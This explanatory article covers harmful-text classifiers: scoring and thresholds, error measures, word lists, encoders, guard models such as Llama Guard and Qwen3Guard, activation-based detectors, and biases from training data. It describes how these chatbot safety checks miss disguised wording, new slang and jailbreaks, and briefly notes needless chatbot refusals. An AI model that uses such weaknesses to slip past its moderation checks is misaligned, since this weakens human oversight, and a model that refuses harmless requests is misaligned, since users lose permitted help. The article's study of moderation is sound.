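# Harmful-text classifiers and their failures on novel and context-dependent content

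## What a harmful-text classifier does

A harmful-text classifier is a program that estimates whether a piece of text belongs to one or more categories of harm, such as hate speech, threats or encouragement of self-harm. Social networks run classifiers on posts and comments, chatbot companies run them on users' messages and the chatbot's replies, and some schools run them on pupils' messages and homework. They use classifiers because there is too much text for people to review. People produce hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram in a single quarter, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), and Meta, which owns both, could not hire enough people to read more than a small fraction of it.

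These programs do well on text that resembles the examples used to build them, but much worse on new wording, hints, and sentences whose meaning depends on who is talking to whom.

### From message to action

Suppose a pupil comments, "You'll be sorry you came to this school," under a classmate's photo. The platform passes the comment to a classifier, which returns a score for each category of harm, usually between 0 and 1. The comment might get 0.62 for threats, 0.48 for harassment and almost nothing for sexual content. Simple word-based programs and large language models calculate these scores in very different ways. A higher score means more confidence that the text belongs in the category, not that the harm is worse. *Moderation*, OpenAI's manual for the free classifier it offers developers, gives the example of a still from a war film that scores 0.86 for violence. That score means only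 that the image very probably shows violence.

Somebody then has to set a threshold, the score at or above which the system flags a text, and decide what happens to flagged texts. Meta (2022) uses one model to predict whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a separate enforcement system to decide whether to delete it, show it to fewer people or send it to a human reviewer. A system can also use two thresholds, as *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) does in a study of hate speech that mixes English with other languages. Texts with low scores pass, those with high scores are flagged automatically, and a person reviews those in between. The study picks the pair of thresholds that sends the fewest texts to reviewers while letting through at most 5% of hateful texts and wrongly flagging at most 10% of non-hateful ones. With thresholds of 0.3 and 0.9, the comment about the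 school would go to a reviewer.

A comment sent for human review might have to wait. Meta (2024) orders its review queue by how severe the possible harm is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules, so a comment that a dozen people have seen can wait behind a viral one. The classifier later trains on the reviewer's decision. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) sets out a phased move to "AI-first enforcement", which shifts more of this work from people to AI. Staff still write the policies and make high-impact decisions, such as the final ruling on an appeal over a disabled account.

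If the classmate pastes the same sentence into a chatbot and asks what to do about it, a classifier that sees only the sentence will still return 0.62, but the right action is to let the chatbot answer. OpenAI accordingly advises developers to treat scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic blocks, and warns that a chatbot's refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful request. Blocking makes more sense when a user has asked for something dangerous and the reply supplies it. A developer can check the reply's scores before showing the reply to the user.

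Messages about suicide need a different response. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, runs a small model over active conversations to detect possible suicidal ideation (thoughts of ending one's life, from passive wishes to active planning) and fiction centred on suicide or self-harm. When the model flags a conversation, a banner directs the user to helplines and trained professionals. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a longer process for adults who opt in. If the automated system detects a serious concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify a person the user has chosen. A small trained team then reviews the case, aiming to finish within an hour. The contact receives a short alert, without any of the conversation, only if the team agrees that the concern is serious.

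*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes research that found chatbots were good at detecting distress but often poor at referring people to resources.

### Harmful according to whom

Most systems cover hate, harassment, threats, sexual content and self-harm, and many add violence and help with crime. OpenAI's classifier has 13 categories, each defined in a sentence or two, and some of the boundaries are hard to guess. Hate covers hatred based on race, religion, disability and similar characteristics, while hatred of other groups, such as chess players, counts as harassment. Threats are subtypes of hate and harassment. The three self-harm categories cover content that promotes or depicts it, statements by people who intend it, and encouragement or instructions. A person who intends self-harm and a person encouraging them can therefore both trigger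 a self-harm flag, though they need different responses.

For a classifier, "harmful" means "breaks this policy", and policies differ and change. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* currently forbids, among other things, dehumanising comparisons and calls for exclusion, with exceptions for satire and for people who quote abuse to condemn it. An earlier version also forbade saying "I don't like" about a protected group, as an expression of contempt, but the current version does not. *Meta's new policies open gate to hate* (Axios, 2025) covered the loosening of the rules in January 2025. A classifier that learned the old rule would now make an error each time it flagged such a statement.

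Self-harm policies also differ between companies. Meta removes content that encourages suicide but lets people discuss it and seek support, according to the suicide and self-injury page of its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*. A post about the writer's own suicidal thoughts can therefore stay up on Facebook, but Anthropic's classifier is designed to flag the same words when someone types them to Claude.

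The disagreements are large enough to distort test results. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) introduced a classifier for chatbot conversations and tested it on public collections of labelled requests. Two language models checked those labels against the developers' policy, and both rejected 16% of them. Nearly nine in ten of the rejected labels were "harmful". A classifier that correctly applies its developers' policy can therefore be marked wrong on such requests.

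Being good at spotting harm in general does not make a model good at applying a particular rule. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, gave several language models the same texts under different instructions. On a set of public comments, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 92% of the harmful ones when any sort of harm counted. When the task was to flag only comments whose author showed harmful intent, it caught 25% of those. The 25% is a rough figure, because the labels for intent came from another language model's ratings and a fixed formula, with human checks on a sample, but the gap is still very large.

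### Counting the errors

A false positive is a harmless text that the classifier flags. A false negative is a harmful text that it lets pass. Take 1,000 messages, 10 of them harmful, and a classifier that flags 30, of which 8 are harmful:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 22 | 968 | 990 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of truly harmful texts that the classifier flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are truly harmful, here 8 out of 30, or 27%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags, here 22 out of 990, or 2.2%. Medical papers call recall "sensitivity" and precision "positive predictive value", and they usually report specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate. The false positive rate looks much better than the precision,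 though both reflect the same 22 mistakes, because harmful texts are rare.

Raw error counts can also mislead when toxic comments are rare. The classifier in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) was tested on 4,000 public comments, of which 316 were toxic. It missed 120 of the toxic comments (38%) and wrongly flagged 118 of the harmless ones (about 3%). The paper takes the similar counts as a sign that the model doesn't lean towards either kind of error, despite the large difference in rates.

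Companies publish some of these measures. Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines precision as the share of content the company acted on that actually broke its rules, which Meta estimates by having people relabel samples. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a precision of around 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. These averages combine many kinds of violation, and both human and automated decisions, so they don't show the precision of a hate or self-harm classifier alone. Precision also doesn't measure how many violations the system missed.

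Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the threshold in the example is lowered until the classifier flags 60 messages, it may catch a ninth harmful one. Recall rises to 90%, but false positives go from 22 to 51 and precision drops to 15%. If the threshold is raised until the classifier flags only 10 messages, perhaps 5 of them will be harmful, which raises precision to 50% but lowers recall to 50%. Ovalle and colleagues measured the same tradeoff in a real classifier, Iris. It caught 78.6% of harmful requests when the threshold was set to flag at most 5% of safe ones, and 88.6% when that limit was 10%. To reduce both kinds of error at once, a developer needs a classifier that better separates harmful from harmless text.

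### Known, novel, implicit and context-dependent text

Known material is text identical or closely similar to examples the system was built or trained on. If moderators have repeatedly removed "Go back where you came from", the same sentence with three exclamation marks is known material. Meta said in 2022 that its technology was very good at finding the same content over and over, but gave a case where it struggled. The system should treat a screenshot of a false health headline as a copy of the original, even with a menu bar across the top, but not a nearly identical picture in which two changed words have made the headline true. If the matching is too loose, the system removes millions of innocent posts, and if it is too strict, it misses the screenshot.

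Novel material is harmful text that differs from the system's training examples in wording, topic, target, setting or period. Suppose pupils at one school start calling classmates from abroad "lamplighters". "No lamplighters at our table" is then hostile, but training examples collected last year would not include this use of the word. Meta wrote in March 2026 that its newer systems can follow fast-changing code words and slang. The performance figures it gave cover scams, sexual solicitation and impersonation, and none separately measures detection of new hateful language.

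Implicit harm is harm that a text conveys without stating it. "Funny how things started going missing the week that family moved in" clearly accuses the family of theft, though none of its words are offensive on their own. Context-dependent text is harmful or harmless depending on who says it, to whom, where, and what happened before. For example, "I know which bus you take home" is reassuring from a parent but frightening from a stranger after a quarrel.

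A text can be several of these at once, as the remark about lamplighters is both novel and implicit. The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Fresh examples can make novel material known within weeks, but no number of examples will settle the sentence about the bus if the classifier has only that sentence. In *Beyond Accuracy*, the missed comments were indirect, rhetorical or dependent on context, while the false alarms were political or emotional comments with strong wording but no harassment.

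### Who bears the cost

When a classifier misses a threat, the person threatened is harmed. When it misses a sign of suicidal thinking, someone who might have seen a helpline number doesn't. Harm across a whole platform is hard to attribute to classifier errors. The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) carried a news-agency account of a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning nonprofit, which analysed nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the US Congress. According to the study, violent threats quadrupled between the six months before Meta eased its moderation in 2025 and the six months after. Meta said it could not address the study's claims because it had not received the report before publication, and added that hateful conduct had not become more prevalent during 2025. The study's finding and Meta's claim about prevalence could both be true, since abuse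 of 100 politicians can rise sharply without changing a platform-wide average. But Meta changed its rules as well as its enforcement, so the rise does not measure what classifiers missed.

False positives affect the people who wrote the harmless text and waste reviewers' time. The school district in Lawrence, Kansas, uses Gaggle, which scans pupils' accounts. Gaggle reported more than 1,200 incidents there in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, and over 200 of the false alarms came from homework, according to an Associated Press analysis published by Fortune (2025). A flag about self-harm can have more serious consequences. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, according to WUSF's *Students have been called to the office — and even arrested* (2025). Some of those pupils may well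 have been in danger, but critics described interventions that followed offhand remarks and could themselves traumatise a child.

Even a low error rate produces many mistakes on a large platform. Meta reported that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. For a hundred billion items, a rate of 0.1% would mean a hundred million wrongful removals.

Choosing a threshold therefore means deciding how many false alarms one miss is worth. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for language models used as moderators, writes the expected cost per message as

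R = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss

where π is the prevalence of harmful text (its share of all messages), FA is the false positive rate, Miss is the share of harmful texts that get through, and λ is the cost of one miss measured in false alarms. For the 1,000 messages above, the original threshold costs 22 + 2λ and the lower one costs 51 + λ. The lower threshold is the better choice only if missing one harmful message is more than 29 times as bad as flagging a harmless one. For a rude comment few people would accept that price, and for a message from someone at risk of suicide many would. The answer can change the choice of model as well as the threshold: in *Safety-Flag*, Qwen2.5-32B had the lowest cost under most conditions, OLMo-2-7B did when harmful text was rare, and Gemma-2-9B came out ahead only when harmful text was both common and costly to miss.

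## How a classifier turns text into a score

### Word lists and stored copies

A word list returns only yes or no, so it could not have given "You'll be sorry you came to this school" a score of 0.62, and none of those words would be on it. A word-list filter puts the text in lower case, strips the punctuation, splits the rest into words and looks each one up in a list that people have written. One match is enough for a flag. Moderators can add a word in seconds and explain any flag by pointing to the word that caused it. But the filter ignores everything around the word, so a list that includes "shot" flags a nurse's message about vaccines, while a threat made of ordinary words goes through.

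Lists do only moderately well even on a task that should suit them. Chatbots tend to refuse requests in stock phrases, and *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested a list of such phrases as a refusal detector. The list got an F1 of 71 out of 100, while a model trained specially to spot refusals got only 74 and GPT-4 got 98. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either of them is low. For example, the classifier in the earlier table, with 27% precision and 80% recall, has an F1 of 40.

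A platform that has already removed a text can also compare new posts with a stored copy. The strictest way is to convert each text into a hash, a short code that changes completely if a single character changes. Looser matching compares overlapping pieces. Cut each text into pairs of neighbouring words, call the two sets of pairs A and B, and divide the number of pairs the texts share by the number that occur in either:

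similarity = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

"Go back where you came from" has five pairs of adjacent words. "Go back to where you came from" has six and shares four of them with the original. The two sentences have seven distinct pairs between them, so their similarity is 4/7, or 0.57. "A man shouted 'go back where you came from' at my mother" has eleven pairs, including all five from the original, and scores 0.45, although the writer is reporting abuse. "Return to your own country" is a close paraphrase of the original but shares no pairs with it, so it scores 0. A threshold of 0.5 would separate the variant from the report of abuse, but no useful threshold would catch the paraphrase.

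### Trained encoders

An encoder can catch a paraphrase because it compares learned patterns instead of exact words. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. A stack of layers then adjusts each vector using the vectors around it, so "shot" ends up with different numbers next to "vaccine" than next to "him". Finally the program combines the results into a single vector h for the whole text, for example by averaging them. Each category c has its own weights w and its own constant b:

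score_c = sigmoid(w_c · h + b_c), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

To compute w · h, the classifier multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds the results. The sigmoid maps the total to a score between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a total of 0.5 gives 0.62, the threat score of the comment about the school.

The weights come from training on texts that people or other models have labelled. For a text with label y (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), the cross-entropy loss measures how wrong the score is:

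loss = −[y × log(score) + (1 − y) × log(1 − score)]

If a text is harmful, a score of 0.62 gives a loss of 0.48 and a score of 0.02 gives 3.9. The training program changes the weights in small steps to reduce the loss. Each change to w is proportional to (y − score) × h, so a confident mistake changes w much more than a confident correct answer does. The program also passes the error back through the encoder's layers, which changes how the encoder calculates h.

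Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that many researchers have used as their standard measure of toxicity, fits this formula closely. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes its design. Most encoders have a fixed vocabulary, so they break a misspelling like "k1ll" into unfamiliar pieces. Perspective's model starts from bytes, the units in which computers store characters, and learns which blocks of one to four bytes to group together. Jigsaw trained it on 38 million labelled comments. On a test set from the service's own traffic in 12 languages, where a perfect score is 1, it averaged 0.910, against 0.840 for a conventional encoder whose vocabulary Jigsaw had built from comments. The conventional encoder was slightly better in English, at 0.982 to 0.977.

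Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day, and Jigsaw is not offering direct help with moving to another service. After that date, researchers will not be able to score new texts with Perspective to compare them with older results.

OpenAI's first widely documented system used a different kind of network but a similar final calculation. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe it in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. They started with a small GPT model, which processes text from left to right and normally predicts the next token. They replaced its output layer with eight small networks, one for each category. Each network reduces h to 256 numbers and then to one. This worked better than a single network with eight outputs because the categories interfered with each other less.

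The team also checked which words the scores depended on. An encoder learns whatever separates the two sets of training examples, which sometimes includes punctuation. The team had noticed that the model could label the phrase "all immigrants." hateful on its own, possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples containing it were hateful. So they deleted tokens from training texts until the score dropped below 0.8, which shrank the texts from an average of 722 characters to 16. About 97% of the key tokens they found this way were unsafe. From the rest, the team learned that full stops could affect the score, that the model had probably memorised some examples, and that it handled typos and disguised words badly. Staff who tried by hand to make the model fail found that it also gave high hate scores to texts with a "#", probably because many of its hateful examples were tweets, and to texts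 with words such as "black", even when the writer was only expressing hatred of black cats.

OpenAI replaced this system in September 2024 with omni-moderation, which it still offers. The new model is based on GPT-4o and accepts images as well as text, according to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), which also describes the scores as better calibrated. If scores are well calibrated, about 70% of the texts that score 0.7 break the policy. The category scores need not add up to 1. In OpenAI's sample output, the war-film still that scored 0.86 for violence also scored 0.38 for graphic violence, and the model flagged only violence.

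Accuracy varies widely between categories. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives the average precision for each category, which measures from 0 to 1 how well the scores rank harmful texts above harmless ones. It is 0.95 for sexual content, 0.84 for self-harm and 0.83 for statements of intent to self-harm, but only 0.67 for self-harm instructions and 0.64 for threatening harassment. OpenAI ran these tests when it released the model, so they don't measure how well it handles language that has appeared since. Both this document and the 2022 paper refer to the same public test set. From the earlier document to the later one, average precision rose from 0.62 to 0.83 for harassment and stayed at about 0.79 for hate.

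All these systems have their policy built into their weights. A developer can change the threshold, but making the model allow satire or adding a category for a new kind of scam requires new labelled examples and more training. The supplier can also change the model while developers are using it. OpenAI warns that policies based on its scores may need recalibration as it upgrades the service.

### Guard models

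A guard model is a language model trained to judge whether a prompt or a reply is harmful under a policy included in its input. Inan, Upasani and colleagues at Meta introduced this design in *Llama Guard* (2023). Llama Guard's input contains a numbered list of forbidden categories with descriptions, the conversation, an instruction to assess either the user or the chatbot, and the required answer format. In one example from the paper, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. Llama Guard labels the question safe and the reply unsafe under the category for criminal planning.

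The first token of the answer is "safe" or "unsafe". Before a language model produces a token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, so a developer can take a score from those two probabilities:

score = p(unsafe) / (p(unsafe) + p(safe))

If "unsafe" has a probability of 0.56 and "safe" has 0.24, the score is 0.70. This is less different from an encoder than it looks. A language model gets each probability from a raw number z, with p proportional to e^z, and substituting that into the formula gives

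score = sigmoid(z_unsafe − z_safe)

In most language models, each z is a weighted sum of the final vector h, so the last step uses the same formula as the encoder. The important difference is that the earlier layers process the policy together with the text, so editing the policy changes h, and therefore the score, without retraining.

A guard model might still learn to ignore the policy in its prompt and apply the one it saw most often in training. Inan and colleagues tried to prevent this by removing the violated category from some training prompts and changing the correct answer to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers so that the model couldn't memorise them.

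The formula throws away every token except two, which can mislead. Suppose a strange input leaves "unsafe" with a probability of 0.002 and "safe" with 0.001. The score is 0.67, although the model has given almost no weight to either answer. Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024), which answers "Yes" or "No" to whether a text violates a policy, includes a correction for this. With its temperature setting at 1, the formula is

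score = (p(Yes) + α) / (p(Yes) + p(No) + 2α)

With α at 0.1, the same two probabilities give 0.50, which better reflects the model's uncertainty. But Google set α to 0 in its reported tests, so those results don't show whether the correction helps. ShieldGemma checks one policy at a time and takes the highest score as the overall score. It is told to answer first and explain afterwards, so the explanation can't affect the score.

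WildGuard judges at once whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. Rao and colleagues illustrate the need for the third judgment with the question "How to kill a Python process?" (a process is a running program). A refusal and a correct answer are both harmless, so a harm score can't distinguish a needless refusal from a correct answer. WildGuard returns only yes or no, as *ShieldGemma* points out, so a developer who uses its output as is has no threshold to adjust.

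Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) adds a third label, "controversial", for texts that some policies would allow and others wouldn't. A developer can count these texts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode), and this choice affects scores more than many differences between models do. The largest version gets an F1 of 69 in strict mode and 81 in loose mode on OpenAI's test set, but 91 and 76 on Aegis, a set of labelled prompts from NVIDIA. The report's headline average uses whichever mode did better on each test, but a developer can't tell which mode would do better on unlabelled messages.

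Most guard models wait for a complete reply. A second version of Qwen3Guard checks each token as the chatbot produces it, so a system can stop a harmful answer before it is complete. This version works more like an encoder than a text generator. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic, describes two classification layers on top of the language model, one for safety and one for the type of harm. Each judgement uses only the tokens produced so far, so a reply that begins with a racist claim in order to refute it could look harmful until the refutation arrives.

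### One sentence, several verdicts

Suppose an engineer whose website keeps crashing writes, "If this happens again, I'm going to kill the server." The sentence is harmless, since killing a server means shutting it down. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic.

A word list with "kill" on it flags the sentence.

For the encoder, suppose h has just two numbers, 1.8 for talk of killing and 1.2 for talk of computers. (A real h has hundreds, and people can seldom name what each one measures.) An encoder trained on plenty of technical chat might have learned weights of 2.0 and −2.5 and a b of −1.0. The total is 3.6 − 3.0 − 1.0 = −0.4, and the score is 0.40. An encoder that saw few computing examples might have a second weight of only −1.0, which makes the total 1.4 and the score 0.80.

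The guard model gets a policy against threats to people, along with the engineer's previous message, "The site has crashed three times today." It gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.03 and "safe" 0.95, so the score is 0.03. If the previous message is instead "Forty minutes and still no food," then "the server" means a waiter, and the probabilities might be 0.60 and 0.35, for a score of 0.63.

| Method | Input | Score | Verdict at a threshold of 0.5 |
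|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | The sentence | None, "kill" matches | Flag |
| Encoder trained on much technical chat | The sentence | 0.40 | Pass |
| Encoder trained on little technical chat | The sentence | 0.80 | Flag |
| Guard model | Policy, message about the website, the sentence | 0.03 | Pass |
| Guard model | Policy, message about the food, the sentence | 0.63 | Flag |

The two encoders disagree because they were trained differently, and neither can be right in both the office and the restaurant if it receives only the sentence. The guard model has the information it needs if the developer includes the earlier message, but its verdict still depends on the policy. A rule against all violent wording, which a children's game might have, would justify a flag in both places, even though most diners who say this are only complaining.

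Real classifiers make the same kind of mistake. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) found that their own encoder had flagged "Like a gun?" as violence and "If I don't burn it down, I'm set back years financially" as non-violent crime. They attribute these errors to trigger words and missing context.

### Models that reason over a policy

Llama Guard gives its verdict in the first token, before it can work through a complicated rule. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a language model released in October 2025 with freely downloadable weights, takes a policy and a text, writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict. The developer writes the policy and can change it the same day. With a rule such as "threats are forbidden, except in fiction or when quoted to report them", the model can decide whether the text contains a threat and then check each exception. A reviewer can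 read the reasoning and find the step that went wrong, although the written steps may not be what produced the verdict.

A graded score is harder to get from a model that reasons before giving its verdict. The reasoning usually makes one verdict almost certain, so the probability at the answer token is close to 0 or 1 even for borderline text. Developers can instead run the model several times and use the share of runs that end in "unsafe" as the score, but this takes several times as much compute.

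The main drawback of reasoning is the extra computation, since the model may write hundreds of tokens before it answers. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B lets developers switch reasoning off when speed matters more, according to *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026). *CoPE* (2025) presents a small language model that developers can steer in a similar way. Including the policy in the input also doesn't guarantee that a model will apply it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, missed most of the comments written with harmful intent.

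### Classifiers that use a model's activations

A chatbot already converts every message into vectors, called activations, to answer it. A classifier can use these activations instead of processing the text again with a second model. The simplest version applies the encoder's formula to the vector from one layer of the chatbot, which adds almost no computation.

Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, use every layer. For each layer they collect the vectors at the last token of many harmful and harmless prompts, and calculate the direction v that best separates the two groups:

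v ∝ S⁻¹ (mean of harmful − mean of harmless)

S measures how much prompts with the same label differ from each other, so the formula gives less weight to directions in which they vary a lot. For a new prompt, the program calculates how closely each layer's vector points along that layer's v, on a scale from −1 to 1. For harmful prompts, this value typically starts near 0 and rises steadily through the layers, while for harmless ones it stays flat or fluctuates. The program summarises the values in seven numbers, such as the final value, the total rise and the layer where the value first becomes high. A network with 288 parameters (adjustable numbers) turns these into a score. The stored directions take up 262 kilobytes for a typical model with 32 layers, compared with about 14 gigabytes for a separate guard model with 7 billion parameters.

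The accuracy depends heavily on which chatbot supplies the activations. With OLMo2-7B, the method averaged an F1 of 89.3 over eight test sets, compared with 87.8 for the best of four unnamed guard models. With the other three chatbots, it averaged between 84.7 and 86.3. The paper emphasizes its results on jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules. On these, the method scored 98.4 with OLMo2-7B, compared with 96.9 for the best guard model, but it scored between 92.1 and 95.8 with the other three chatbots, below two of the guard models. On OpenAI's test set, even with OLMo2-7B, it scored more than eight points below the best guard model.

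This method needs access to the chatbot's internals, so the company that runs the model can use it, but a customer who only receives its replies can't. The directions are also specific to one model, so the company has to recalculate them after an upgrade.

### Small multi-task models

Guard models with billions of parameters are slow to run on every message. Two systems from May 2026 return to encoders but keep the labels in the input. GLiGuard, from the company Fastino Labs, has 0.3 billion parameters. Its input starts with the names of the tasks and their possible labels, such as "violence" and "hate", with a marker before each label. The text to be classified comes after them. Every token can influence every other, so the vector at the "violence" marker reflects both the label and the text. A small network turns each marker's vector into a score. One pass covers the safety of the prompt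 or reply, 14 categories of harm and 11 types of jailbreak, while a typical guard model generates its answers one token at a time.

Zaratiana and colleagues then combine the scores with a fixed rule that counts a prompt as unsafe if the harm task returns any category other than "benign", regardless of the main safety task's output. The rule raised the average F1 on prompts from 87.0 to 87.7. It helped on test sets full of obvious attacks but lowered the result on OpenAI's more ambiguous texts from 73 to 69.

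Opir, from the companies Knowledgator and Wordcab, makes one vector for the text and one for each label, then scores how well each label matches the text. Its training data covers 996 labels, including some for harmless discussion of sensitive subjects. The largest version has roughly 400 million parameters. The smallest, Opir-edge, is built on an encoder with 32 million parameters and only classifies text as safe or unsafe.

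Both papers compare their models with larger guard models. Each F1 figure below is the average of the results for the harmful and harmless classes, and the times are for a text of 1,024 tokens.

| Model | Parameters | F1 on prompts, GLiGuard's five tests | F1, Opir's twelve tests | Time in GLiGuard's tests | Time in Opir's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opir-edge | 0.03 billion | – | 62 | – | 9 ms |
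| GLiGuard | 0.3 billion | 88 | 69 | 73 ms | 29 ms |
| Opir, largest version | about 0.4 billion | – | 80 | – | 26 ms |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 88 | 76 | – | 243 ms |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 7 billion | 89 | 79 | – | 309 ms |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 89 | 75 | 486 ms | 91 ms |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 8 billion | – | 81 | – | 98 ms |

The small models are clearly faster, but the size of the gap varies between tests. GLiGuard was nearly seven times as fast as Qwen3Guard in its developers' own test and about three times as fast in Opir's. One likely reason is that the large models ran on vLLM, software designed to serve language models quickly, in Opir's test, but on a more basic library in GLiGuard's. The smaller gap is more relevant to a company choosing a classifier, since the company would probably use fast software too.

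The accuracy figures need similar care. GLiGuard matches much larger models in its own paper but falls well behind them in Opir's, which uses a different mix of tests. The largest Opir model almost ties with the best guard model, but its training data includes parts of the WildGuard and Aegis collections, and it scores especially well on prompts from those two (98 and 93). It scores 61 on OpenAI's test set, where Nemotron Safety Guard scores 77. A later section covers drops like this on unfamiliar material.

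Naming the type of harm is harder than detecting it. Across 17 test sets, the largest Opir model averaged 54% accuracy at assigning categories, and GLiGuard averaged 40%. A platform that sends threats to one team and self-harm to another would need to check the category labels before relying on them.

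## How training examples are chosen and labelled

The two encoders that gave different results for the text about killing the server used the same formula and differed only in their training examples. Many of real classifiers' mistakes also come from the texts their builders collected or the labels people gave those texts.

### Where the examples come from

Harmful text is so rare that random samples contain little of it. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) cites a 2018 estimate by Founta and others that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive. At those rates, 10,000 random tweets would contain about 10 to 300 abusive ones. Some researchers still sample at random, as in HateDay, which uses tweets from a single day, but most dataset builders look where they expect to find abuse. They search for keywords, collect comments from users whom others have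 reported, or choose pages about heated subjects.

The classifier also learns patterns that come from how its training examples were chosen. Wiegand and colleagues examined six public datasets, including the most widely used, about 16,000 tweets that Waseem and Hovy published in 2016. Waseem and Hovy had searched for words likely to turn up abuse, and many of the tweets they found were about whether women should commentate on football. As a result, "football", "commentator" and "announcer" appeared almost exclusively in abusive tweets. Wiegand and colleagues trained a simple classifier on this dataset and ran it on 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. It labelled 70% of them abusive, but when the team read the tweets, they found that at most 5% were.

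Tests on the same dataset hide this problem, because the test tweets come from the same searches. The classifier had an F1 of 80 on tweets held back from its own dataset, but only 53 to 62 on the other five datasets. Classifiers trained on the two large datasets closest to random samples scored about 85 on each other's tests. Sampling may not explain the whole gap, since those two datasets also contained more explicit abuse, which is easier to detect. The shortcut was especially misleading for implicit abuse, because a sexist remark with no offensive words could get the right label just for mentioning football.

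A classifier can also learn to recognise authors. Arango, Pérez and Poblete found in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (2019) that two users had written 65% of the hateful tweets in the Waseem and Hovy dataset. They calculated that a program that only recognised those two users would get an F1 score of 87. Two published systems had reported scores of 93 and 94, but information from the test tweets had leaked into their training. One team, for example, duplicated the hateful tweets before splitting the data, so copies of the same tweet ended up in both the training and test sets. With these mistakes corrected, the systems scored 73 and 80. When Arango and colleagues also made sure that no user appeared in both sets, the scores fell to 44 and 35.

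They then tried to repair the dataset by keeping at most 250 tweets per user in each class and adding hateful tweets by other people. On a third dataset, F1 for hateful tweets rose from about 21 to 53 for one system and 62 for the other, but both systems were mostly flagging more tweets, hateful or not. Recall rose from about 13% to 64% and 87%, while the false positive rate rose from under 7% to 58% and 68%. The repair also raised the share of hateful tweets in the training set from 32% to 42%, which probably explains some of the extra flags.

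Current models learn from far more text before they are trained to moderate, so they depend less on any single set of tweets. Builders still take shortcuts when choosing examples. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) searched X for three slurs, then used an older classifier's scores to help choose which posts to study. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reports that multilingual guard models rely heavily on machine translations of English safety data. Translation is an inexpensive way to add languages, but the resulting data lacks insults that exist only in the target language, such as those unique to Amharic.

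### Identity words and dialect

The word "gay" can become a warning sign in the same way as "football". Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, describe an early toxicity classifier that gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high score. It had trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In the test set from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training set had the same share, then

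P(toxic | "gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

A comment containing the word "gay" was six times as likely to be toxic as an average comment. A classifier that raises its toxicity score whenever it finds the word will make fewer mistakes in training, even though the word is harmless.

Dixon and colleagues measured the bias by putting 51 identity terms into sentence templates, such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [term]". This produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. For each term they calculated how far its false positive rate was from the overall rate, then added up the differences. They retrained the classifier with 4,620 extra passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen to supply harmless uses of the worst-affected terms, and the total fell by 29%. Adding the same number of random passages raised it by 5%, so the improvement came from the choice of examples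 rather than the quantity. Performance on ordinary comments barely changed. Most of the bias remained, and the method only works for terms that somebody thinks to check.

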